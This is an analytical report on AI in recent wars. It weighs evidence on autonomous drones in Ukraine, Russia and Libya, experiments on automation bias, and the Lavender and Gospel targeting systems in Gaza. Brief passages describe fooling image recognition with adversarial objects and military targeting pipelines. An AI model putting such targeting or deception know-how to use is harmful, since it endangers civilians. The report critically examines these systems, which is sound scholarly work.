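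The share has probably grown since then. The newsletter Trench Art dates large-scale use of AI in Ukraine's short-range drones to 2025 and in its medium-range winged drones to 2026. The share also varies greatly by model. CSIS reports that every mass-produced version of the Molniya has basic AI functions, and that Russia launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 Lancets.

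Even a good production figure would not show how many strikes used the software, because a pilot with a clear signal may never need it. Drones that select their own targets appear to make up a tiny fraction of the total. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard said that what exists is "task-level autonomy", such as automatic tracking and terminal guidance.

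### What makers claim and what wreckage shows

Manufacturers have a commercial reason to advertise autonomy, and their hardware does not always support their claims. The Russian company Kronshtadt promoted its Orion drone as a step towards autonomous flight and swarms. Ukrainian specialists who took apart captured Orions found none of the advanced onboard computing this would need, and CSIS classes the drone as conventionally piloted. Ukrainian specialists told CSIS that video of a Lancet striking a naval drone looked more like a person was steering it than software.

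Officials in attacked countries may also overstate autonomy, because an enemy's "killer robot" attracts attention and aid. Ukrainian Major General Vladyslav Klochkov called a new version of Russia's Shahed attack drone a "digital predator" that picks the most valuable target by itself, according to Tom's Hardware. The drone contains an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small civilian computer that can run image recognition. United24 Media reported that investigators found the same module in another Shahed, which an operator could possibly have guided remotely. A single component is therefore weak evidence of autonomy, and investigators have to combine several findings.

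| Found in the wreckage | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A computer able to run image recognition | The drone could have analysed its camera picture | The computer handled only navigation or terminal guidance |
| No antenna or modem | Nobody steered the drone by radio | The drone flew to fixed coordinates |
| Stored pictures of terrain | The drone could navigate without GPS | A person chose the exact target in advance |
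| Code listing types of object to attack | The software could pick out objects of those types | It only refined the aim at a place a person had chosen |

### Claims from Libya and Chasiv Yar

The best-known claim of weapons choosing their own targets concerns Libya. In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar with drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target. The panel wrote that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

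That sentence describes how the weapons were set up and does not identify a particular attack. Haftar's troops suffered heavy losses, but the panel attributed them to ordinary armed drones and autonomous weapons together. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from the US military academy at West Point, refers to "possible use" and notes that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons killed anyone. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* reported that the maker, STM, says the Kargu can select targets using machine learning. A person can also fly it manually. ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* includes the episode as a teaching case and cautions that the facts in such material may not always be proven. Libya is therefore evidence that a weapon advertised as autonomous reached a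 battlefield, but it does not establish that one chose and killed a person.

In another claim, made public in June 2026, Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that Ukrainian forces had switched ten drones to "Terminator mode" near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. By his account, the drones cut their links, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal reports that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. As a developer, Kokhanovskyy may know what happened in a secret trial, but he also benefits from the reputation it brings. The claim is plausible but remains unproven without video, logs or a second witness.

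Ukraine's official position makes confirmation unlikely. According to Tom's Hardware, the country bans fully autonomous final-stage targeting of people, although officials have discussed relaxing the ban with defence companies. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* says that Ukraine has no formal definition of an autonomous weapon, so the ban's limits are uncertain. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukrainian forces are testing AI that selects targets in Russian-occupied Crimea. His statement is stronger evidence than a developer's story because it is an admission from someone who was in charge, but no deaths from those tests are on record.

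### The Russian V2U

The V2U, a Russian attack drone, has left more physical evidence. Ukrainian military intelligence said in June 2025 that Russian forces were using it on the Sumy front and that its key feature was an ability to "autonomously search for and select targets" (Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). The drone contained a Jetson Orin computer module. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that Russia flew the drones in groups of two to about six. The trade publication Calibre Defence cautioned that the hardware could find and attack Ukrainian forces only if its developers had trained the software well.

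CSIS describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. It treats this as a sign that the V2Us selected the target autonomously, and Vision of Humanity later repeated the account. But V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 still had mobile-phone modems, and United24 Media reported that operators could take manual control through a Ukrainian phone network. A person watching the video could have noticed the group and changed the V2Us' course. The incident is evidence of an attack on civilians, but it doesn't establish whether a person or the software selected them unless investigators can show that nobody was connected.

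The V2Us in the later wreckage, from October and November 2025, had no modem or other outside communication system, so nobody could have steered them by radio. CSIS also reports that the drones run a trained version of YOLOv5, a widely available network for detecting objects in images. It concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone in combat. "Likely" fits the evidence, which shows what the drones could do but does not tie a particular death to a choice the software made.

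### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. *The New York Times* investigated the attack. Other published accounts largely retell its findings, so all of them together count as one source. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out the evidence. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Russian drones recovered in the city had cameras and Jetson Orin modules but no antennas to link them to an operator. Ukrainian experts said unencrypted data on a module included terrain images and code showing what the drone had learned to attack.

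The reporters saw and photographed the modules in two drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that they were its product. The newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Only Ukrainian officials, who represent one side in the war, link the software to that drone and describe what its code contained. This is still the strongest public case, because the missing antennas, the radio silence and the target code all suggest that the drone operated autonomously. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS calls it the first documented case of a Russian autonomous drone killing civilians, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

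People decided more about this strike than the phrase "fully autonomous" suggests, though *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) also uses it. Operators had sent the drone to the petrol station, where its software was supposed to find a propane tank by itself. This meets the ICRC's definition of autonomous selection because no person picked the object to strike, but the choice was confined to one site.

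The drone failed to get round a nearby building and exploded there before reaching a tank, so the immediate cause of the deaths was apparently poor flying, not a mistake in recognising the target. A pilot might have steered round the building or turned away on seeing people, but might also have hit the tank and killed more. Whoever aimed an explosive drone at a petrol station in a city endangered the people there, whatever guided its last few metres.

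In November 2026 the Norwegian Refugee Council, an aid organisation, published *Speed, Scale and Disregard* (McAvoy, Rogers and Gillard, 2026). The foreword cites other people's reports of at least one case in which a drone with onboard AI "apparently selected a target without human oversight", but gives no place or date. The description fits the Zaporizhzhia case, so it should not count as another case or as independent confirmation.

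Small Wars Journal warns that weapons without a data link may leave investigators no operator logs or video. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators had unexploded drones with readable memory, so they learned more about the targeting than they could have from most wreckage. Russia could encrypt the modules, and investigators of a later strike might then recover the same computer without learning what targets it had been searching for.

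## What experiments show about machine recognition and human oversight

After a real strike, outsiders rarely learn what the target was, so they cannot count the mistakes made by the software or by the people checking it. In an experiment, researchers can count them because they set the right answer in advance. Most experiments on military AI test whether people catch a machine's errors. Researchers look for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice, and for its opposite, algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject that advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

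Both failures have killed people. In 2003, the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air-defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people, according to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). In 1988, the combat system of the American cruiser USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). The crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down, killing all 290 people on board.

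### Advice that people cannot check

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants played 12 rounds of a simulated drone mission. In each round, they saw eight greyscale images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

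The first experiment involved 135 people from a university sample and the second 423 people online. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 percent of cases in the first experiment and 67.3 percent in the second. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent in the first and from 65.0 to 41.3 percent in the second. The robot's appearance made little difference, as participants changed their minds in 67.9 percent of cases with a talking humanoid and 65.1 percent with a machine that responded only in a text box.

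However, the participants could check the robot only against their memory of a brief flash, because nothing in the returning image showed who was there. In the second experiment, they also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, by 3.78 to 2.85 on a five-point scale. Deferring to it made sense if they believed this, but the belief was wrong, and they could not correct it because nobody told them which answers had been right.

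Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble real military procedure. But it has something in common with one kind of targeting work. An officer who receives a judgement about a man based on thousands of phone records also has no picture to compare it with, and may never find out whether it was correct.

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received advice, right or wrong at random, from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst. The chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with some, and 16 percent for those with the most. The researchers conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it.

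That measure counts every switch, including switches to the right answer, which are not bias. The participants also did little better than chance in five practice rounds with a clear view and no time limit, getting an average of 2.65 right when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice, so the survey is weak evidence about how a trained crew would behave.

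### Tests with cadets and soldiers

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared their results with those of the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where the visible features were enough to find the right answer, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of rounds and the civilians in 9.0 percent. These percentages include the rounds in which the advice was correct, about half the total. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and civilians 18.2 percent.

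The cadets identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly during practice, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. The gap in following wrong advice remained after the researchers adjusted for this difference and for knowledge of AI. They think West Point's training is the likely reason but can't prove it. The civilians also took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

The study reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent, which would make aversion a far bigger problem than automation bias. These figures look inflated. Each cadet completed five easier rounds, and AI gave advice in about four of every nine rounds, so 236 cadets would produce about 524 easier rounds with advice. The analysis covers 516. It therefore appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, although the paper describes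 a narrower selection. If so, a cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI agreed would be counted as rejecting correct advice.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as having had "extensive testing and training" as when it was described as still being tested. The civilians made no such distinction. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the advice was equally accurate under both descriptions. Relying on test results is sensible, but it protects officers from bad advice only to the extent that the tests are reliable.

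*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports an Australian experiment with a different outcome. In it, 81 trainee officers watched video clips through the sights of a simulated remote-controlled gun and decided whether to shoot the person who appeared. Some clips carried correct labels imitating those of recognition software, some carried incorrect ones, and others had none. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy made a statistically significant difference to the decisions.

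The researchers had warned the trainees that labels might be wrong, which probably encouraged them to rely on what they saw themselves. In a longer paper on the same experiments, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues limit the finding to fairly simple situations in which people feel confident about what they see. The sample was also so small that the experiments could have missed a moderate effect.

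The object the person carried made a much larger difference. In one set of clips, a stranger came out of a cabin with either a rifle or a camera, and trainees decided correctly far less often when it was a camera. If the published coefficients come from a standard logit model, they imply about 93 percent correct decisions for the rifle and 29 percent for the camera in the higher-resolution clips. The correct decision for the camera was to hold fire, so trainees apparently shot a harmless person most of the time in those clips. Correct labels did not measurably reduce this error, which weakens the case that better recognition software alone will protect civilians.

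The largest military sample comes from Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when human analysts rather than the software had supplied the intelligence, especially when the strike was likely to harm many civilians. More detailed information removed the difference. One of the researchers, Shereshevsky (2026), writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that they found no automation bias, but he warns that this is "a single study with clear limitations".

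The comparison shows which source people preferred, but not whether they could tell a wrong target from a right one. A person who trusts human analysts slightly more than software may still trust both too much. The effect of the extra detail is ambiguous for the same reason. The abstract describes more thoughtful evaluation, but a convincing explanation for a mistaken target could just as well lead someone to approve it. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that some explanations increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

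Advice can also change how future officers weigh lives. For *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human assistant in command exercises. The cadets then chose, on a five-step scale, how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. After their assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 48.8 percent of those with a robot and 47.6 percent of those with a human changed their answer. Of the 30 who changed, 28 changed again after the opposite advice.

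The dilemma had no single right answer, so the cadets had no error to catch. No comparison group answered the question twice without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers because they reconsidered rather than because of the advice. Still, proportionality requires this type of judgement, and the cadets' answers were easy to move in either direction. A system that recommends an acceptable level of civilian harm could influence that judgement even if all its facts are correct.

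### How far the participants stand in for trained crews

The experiments conflict less than their main findings suggest. People relied on the machine when they had only a faint memory to check it against, and largely ignored it when they could watch the scene themselves. An analyst checking a label on a clear drone image would therefore be fairly well placed to catch a mistake, while an officer reading a ranked list of names would be badly placed. This is an interpretation, because no single study has compared the two situations directly.

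Experiments on students and online volunteers can show how a display or a piece of advice affects judgement in general. The West Point results suggest that such experiments overstate how often military trainees follow bad advice. But cadets have not spent months using one system. With that experience, a crew may learn where its software fails, or may stop checking for failures because they are so rare.

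Some evidence supports the second possibility. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. In the aircraft and drone experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time. Staying attentive is harder for an officer who has just accepted 200 correct labels in a row than for a student in the fifth round of a game. The experiments may therefore underestimate how much people over-rely on accurate systems.

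The aircraft test also could not measure errors of omission, where people fail to act because the machine has not alerted them. These errors may matter more for hospitals. If a clinic is missing from the map, the officer has no wrong advice to reject and must notice that the clinic is absent. The time pressure also differs, because the test allowed a few seconds to judge one shape, while a real approval, even at the speeds reported from Gaza, must also consider bystanders and the law.

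Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, examined what makes senior American officers trust AI in strategic decisions, not whether they catch its mistakes. The sample came from the US Army and Naval War Colleges, according to a conference abstract, *AI, Trust, and the War-Room* (2025). Trust affects how much people check, but an officer who reports little trust in AI may still miss a mistake when tired.

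### Why a wounded soldier is harder to recognise than a tank

The most familiar tests of image recognition use ordinary photographs. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), Hendrycks and Dietterich added fog, snow, blur and other distortions to a standard set of pictures and found that accuracy dropped sharply. In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019), Alcorn and colleagues rotated computer models of familiar objects such as school buses. A network that recognised the objects in their usual positions misidentified them in 97 percent of the possible orientations.

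Image recognition can also be deliberately deceived. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018), Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a plastic turtle with a surface pattern that made a network classify it as a rifle from almost every angle. The networks in all these experiments are now old, and current models cope much better with bad weather and odd views, so the scores should not be applied to a drone built in 2026. The experiments still show why a high score on clear pictures is not enough, since a drone may see an ambulance from above, through smoke, with half its roof burned away.

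The ICRC warns that enemies in combat may try to make the software fail by tampering with data or exploiting a system's weaknesses. Regan and Davidovic (2023), in *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, describe such systems as brittle, meaning that they work poorly outside the circumstances for which their developers prepared them. Developers can't test every combination of weather, terrain, damage and deception. Rare scenes, such as a stretcher party under fire, also tend to have fewer training images than common ones, such as a parked lorry.

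Even with perfect pictures, recognising a person's status is a different problem from recognising a vehicle. A tank has the same shape whatever its crew intends, but a soldier's protection depends on his condition, actions and intentions, any of which can change in seconds. A man lying still may be unconscious, dead, asleep or aiming a rifle. Article 8(a) of Additional Protocol I defines the wounded as people who need medical care and refrain from hostile acts, so blood on a uniform is not enough to establish that a soldier is protected. Many serious injuries also show no blood from the air.

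Raised hands or a white cloth may clearly signal surrender, but a soldier with a broken arm cannot raise both hands, and one who drops a rifle may be changing weapons. A single video frame of first aid can also mislead. Someone kneeling with one hand inside a casualty's jacket could be stopping a haemorrhage, searching for documents or taking grenades. A few more seconds of video might make it obvious to a person, especially one who knows that a shell landed there a minute ago. The ICRC calls these signals "highly contextual" and doubts that a machine process can recognise them reliably.

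Language models can use some of this context if somebody describes it in words, so written tests of the law of war are easier than applying it on the battlefield. A question that begins "a wounded soldier has dropped his weapon" already includes the facts that are hardest to establish. A correct answer shows that the model can apply the rule to those facts, but not that it could recognise the soldier in a drone feed or detect that a report had left out his injury.

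### Weapons that call off a strike on a red cross

Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott propose a more limited use of recognition in *The Humanitarian Imperative for Minimally-Just AI in Weapons* (2021). Software would identify some things a weapon must not attack, such as a clearly displayed red cross or a recognised sign of surrender, and prevent the strike. It could rule out targets but not select them, so a person would still have to choose a lawful one.

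When jamming cuts a drone's link after lock-on, its pilot cannot react to an ambulance that drives into view, but onboard software could still turn the drone away. The software would not have to understand the whole scene to do this. If it missed a red cross, the people there would be no worse off than with an ordinary weapon, provided nobody had relied on the software to find it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 out of 1,000 planned strikes would hit medical sites, half of these sites show no emblem, and the software recognises 80 percent of the visible emblems. It would prevent four of the ten strikes. If it also wrongly stopped 1 percent of the other 990, the attacker would lose about ten lawful attacks. A commander would have to accept that loss in advance, perhaps while under fire.

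The software's largest weakness is that it would miss unmarked medical sites and vehicles. Medical teams that expect deliberate attacks may hide their emblems, work in cellars or use ordinary vans. The software could even increase the risk to these teams if officers took the absence of an alarm as proof that they had checked for medical sites. The West Point experiment could not measure such errors of omission.

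If a red cross reliably stops enemy drones, fighters also have more reason to paint one on an ammunition lorry. The attacker would probably respond by adding a switch to override the software, and real ambulances would again depend on the attacker's restraint. A better design would stop the strike and refer the case to a person, who could look for evidence of misuse and issue the warning the law requires. A drone without a working link would have to abandon the attack.

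Designers must also decide how much certainty to require of the software. *The comparative ethics of artificial-intelligence methods for military applications* (Rowe, 2022) discusses building rules about civilians into military software. Such rules need thresholds, and someone has to defend, for example, accepting a 0.6 probability of killing a civilian. Rowe, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, thinks explicit rules could still do better than people whose hatred of a nationality or religion affects their judgement. But he also notes that many software safety features are seldom activated, so users cannot tell whether they work. This problem applies to a red-cross detector, which might go months without a red cross to detect.

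The proposal offers the least protection against an attacker who wants to hit medical staff. Such an attacker can leave the software out, switch it off, or use it to find ambulances and strike them. The software could reduce accidental strikes by forces that already try to obey the law, but deliberate attacks on health care would need other remedies. Publishing a good ambulance detector might also help the people who carry out such attacks.

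### Error rates in the field

None of these experiments measures how often a fielded system is wrong in combat. Laboratory figures cannot establish that rate, because it depends on the place, the enemy, the age of the data and the people using the system. A recognition test would also miss some of the worst mistakes. For example, software that correctly outlined the school building in Minab would pass, even if the underlying map still showed a military base.

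To calculate a field error rate, a military would have to find out what had been at each proposed target, which is difficult. Fighters and civilians may be buried under the same rubble, and usually nobody goes back to check a target that an officer turned down. Strike records alone would also leave out the hospitals and families that the system failed to show, unless someone on the ground reported them.

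Partial records would still be useful. *AI for Military Decision Making*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, recommends that military units appoint officers to document AI flaws and user mistakes, much as the armed services already report accidents. Regan and Davidovic want testing to continue after deployment and to be repeated, at least in part, when a system moves to a new environment. They would also compare the system with the available alternatives, including people working without AI. For that comparison, armies would have to measure the older method's error rate with the same care.

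## What investigations found about AI target lists in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers told journalists that the army had checked a sample of names from Lavender, a system that scores people in Gaza by how likely they are to be militants, and found about one in ten to be wrong. This is the closest thing to a published field error rate for an AI targeting system. A second system, the Gospel, proposes buildings to strike, and a tracking tool reported as "Where's Daddy?" alerts officers when a marked person arrives home. Human Rights Watch (2024) notes that none of the three is an autonomous weapon, because a person decides separately whether to attack.

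Most of what outsiders know about these tools comes from anonymous officers who spoke to the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call. The war they describe began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas-led fighters killed around 1,200 people in Israel and abducted about 240. Israel started bombing Gaza the same day.

### The Gospel and the supply of targets

An Israeli military spokesperson said on 2 November 2023 that a system called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) used automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace, according to +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*. One of the seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence interviewed for the article said that the software processes more data than tens of thousands of officers could. Others said that it recommends targets including the homes of suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. A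 person looks at each target before the attack but need not spend long on it.

The officers said that in earlier wars, at 100 to 200 strikes a day, the air force had no targets of military value left on its list after three weeks in 2014 and after 10 days in 2021. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army had at times produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while in 2021 "the machine" produced 100 a day. In the first 35 days of the new war, the military struck 15,000 targets, or about 429 a day, compared with about 136 a day in 2021.

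The increase also had causes other than software. The army had set up a targeting division with hundreds of staff in 2019, and after 7 October it relaxed its limits on civilian deaths. It also struck many "power targets", such as residential towers, universities and banks, which made up 1,329 of the 2,687 targets in the first five days. Officers who had worked on such strikes in earlier wars said the main purpose was to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas. Human Rights Watch points out that international humanitarian law has no such category, so each tower would still have to qualify as a military objective.

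### How Lavender scored people

Lavender draws on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Woodcock and Rehak (2026), an international lawyer and a computer scientist, list phone locations, call records, camera footage, payments and family ties among its inputs. They gave this list in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org, and took it from journalists' work.

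Lavender probably scores people using "positive-unlabelled learning". Human Rights Watch found this method described in a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, about a tool "for finding new terrorists". The organisation believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. Developers label the people they already regard as militants and leave everyone else unlabelled, both civilians and unidentified militants. The algorithm looks for features that the labelled people share, then scores the whole population by resemblance to them. Because the developers have no list of confirmed civilians, they cannot easily measure how often the method flags civilians.

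Nobody outside the military knows which features Lavender uses. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who headed Unit 8200, describes a similar machine whose features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The last two are poor signs of militancy during a bombing campaign. By late November 2023 the war had displaced 1.7 million people within Gaza, and many of them must have moved more than once.

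Almost everyone in Gaza received a score from 1 to 100, and officers set the threshold above which a person became a potential target. A senior officer identified as B. said they lowered the threshold on days without enough targets because commanders kept demanding more.

### From a score to a strike on a home

Abraham (2024) reports in *‘Lavender’* the accounts of six officers who had worked with AI-generated targets during the war. They said that about two weeks into the war, the army allowed officers to adopt the Lavender system's lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. Staff had first checked several hundred names by hand and judged that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. From then on, officers were supposed to treat the system's output much like an order.

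For a suspected junior member, the only remaining identity check was for an officer to confirm that the target was male, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. B. spent about 20 seconds on each check and did dozens a day. At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check would catch a woman whom Lavender had flagged by mistake, but not a man.

Officers then entered names into "Where's Daddy?" and similar programs, which tracked thousands of people at once and sent an alert when one of them entered his family home. One officer added about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm further technical details. It also warns that phone location cannot reliably establish that a particular person is in a particular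 place. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the army bombed the man who now had it at home with his family.

Three officers told Abraham that the army used only unguided bombs against junior targets, to save more expensive bombs. An unguided bomb dropped on a house of a few floors brought the building down on everyone inside.

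Officers also had to compare the expected civilian deaths with a limit. Five of the officers in the Gospel investigation said that each target file contained an estimate of civilian deaths, and that a general order such as "Collateral Damage 5" allowed strikes on every target where five or fewer civilians were expected to die. B. said that in the first week nobody really counted the people in each house, because the officers could not tell who was at home.

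Human Rights Watch found another possible source of bad estimates in May 2024, when it discovered data that the military had apparently put online by mistake. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks, and its population figures matched a ten-year-old census. The data resembled press descriptions of a system that tracked evacuation by phone. If planners relied on such a system, a block full of people whose phones had no power could look nearly empty.

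The best-known figures from the Lavender investigation do not all have the same backing.

| Reported figure | Who gave it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| About 37,000 people flagged | Four officers; B. called it the peak | The longest version of the list, not the number of people struck |
| About 10 percent wrong | Officers describing an internal check of several hundred names | Whether a flagged person was affiliated with Hamas |
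| About 20 seconds | B., about his own work | Confirming that the target was male, before a separate look at expected civilian deaths |
| 15 or 20 civilian deaths allowed | Two officers, one for each figure | Each junior target in the first weeks |
| More than 100 civilian deaths allowed | Several officers | Some strikes on senior commanders |

The limit for junior targets also moved. B. remembered 15 in the first week, then five, then a higher number again.

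B., the source for much of this, said Lavender had "proven itself" and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His account of the short checks is more credible because he had no obvious wish to discredit the system.

The officers disagree about dates. One of them, E., said the mass bombing of junior members lasted only a week or two. Others said the order to rely on Lavender came about two weeks into the war, and that tens of thousands of people were being tracked a few weeks after that. If E. is right, officers may have bombed straight from the list for only a short time. The officers said that by April 2024 the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets for strikes on homes.

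### The Israeli military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected most of this in a statement to the Guardian, which had received the officers' accounts from +972. The IDF said it did not use any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources on members of armed groups, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's own further restrictions.

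In the statement, the military also denied having any general limit on civilian deaths. It said that commanders assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each strike, using the information available beforehand, and do not attack when the harm would be excessive. It described unguided bombs as standard weapons in developed armed forces and said that its pilots release them at a point the aircraft's computer calculates for high precision. The clear majority of its munitions, it said, were guided. It considered members of Hamas' military wing lawful targets under rules that had not changed during the war, and accused Hamas of placing fighters and equipment in homes, hospitals and schools. It said that it investigates exceptional incidents, and it rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

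Parts of both accounts can be true, because the military describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did on shift. The military does not deny that Lavender exists, and its spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended using the software to collect and analyse information (UPI, 2024). The officers agreed that Hamas builds tunnels under hospitals and uses ambulances to move around, but they said that most of the homes they marked had no military activity.

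The army's denial that it uses any predictive system is harder to accept. In 2023, the head of AI at Unit 8200 described such a system in a private lecture at Tel Aviv University and said the army first used it in 2021. Israeli media reported the lecture at the time. The denial would be true if that system was not Lavender and the army had since abandoned it, but nobody has said so.

Usage records could settle the dispute over approvals, because software of this kind normally stores who opened a file and for how long, but the military has not released any. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the London defence institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports without access to the systems, but that the evidence so far suggests the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

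### Testimony and analysis from 2026

In September 2026 a documentary added more witnesses. In *‘NAZA’*, an article about their film of the same name, Abraham and Szor (2026) say they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, over three years. The title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. One officer described hundreds of cases in which he cleared a strike knowing that a family was at home, with a television on or a baby crying. The directors also report that in many cases the intended target turned out not to be there.

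If that is right, the military advantage that was supposed to justify the deaths was zero. But not all 24 soldiers are new witnesses. Yuval Abraham, one of the film's two directors, also wrote the Lavender investigation, and the directors say they had already published some of the testimony in earlier articles. The military disputes the film's allegations, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA as it becomes available to watch* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* presents an interview about how the military uses AI to assess and reduce collateral damage. Software that estimates the number of people in a house could do that, but it could equally help an officer stay just under a limit of 20.

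Human Rights Watch discussed Lavender again in its June 2026 briefing, as an example of automation bias. The briefing relies on the +972 investigation for the facts, so it does not confirm them independently. Automation bias may also not be quite the right explanation. In the experiments with Israeli military personnel, participants were free to distrust the software, and some did, whereas the officers in Gaza say that their superiors told them to accept Lavender's output. Training people to be sceptical would do little to counter such an instruction.

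### What a 10 percent error rate means

A test can sound accurate and still flag many civilians when militants are a small part of the population. In a hypothetical population of 1,000,000 adults, 30,000 are militants. A test that correctly flags 90 percent of the militants and clears 98 percent of the civilians would flag 27,000 militants and 19,400 civilians, so 42 percent of the people flagged would be civilians. To reduce that share to 10 percent, the test would have to clear about 99.7 percent of civilians.

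Staff checked names that Lavender had selected, so the army's reported error rate of 10 percent is the share of the list that was wrong. On a list of 37,000 people, that is 3,700.

That number is a rough estimate. If the sample contained 400 names, sampling error alone would put the error rate anywhere from about 7 to 13 percent, or 2,600 to 4,800 people. The changing threshold is a bigger problem. Lowering it adds people who resemble known militants less, so the longest list probably contained a larger share of mistakes than the sample did. The check also counted affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than membership of its military wing. If 90 percent of the 37,000 names were correct, Lavender had found 33,300 militants, more than the roughly 30,000 Hamas members in Israel's estimate. The difference could be due to members of Islamic Jihad or to a loose definition of affiliation.

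The figure of 3,700 counts people on a target list, and nobody has published how many of them the army attacked. The figure also excludes everyone who was at home with them.

### Three causes of death

Civilians died in these strikes because the army attacked the wrong person, accepted a number of civilian deaths around a correctly identified target, or chose to attack the target at home. Only the first is a classification error, and it may account for the fewest deaths.

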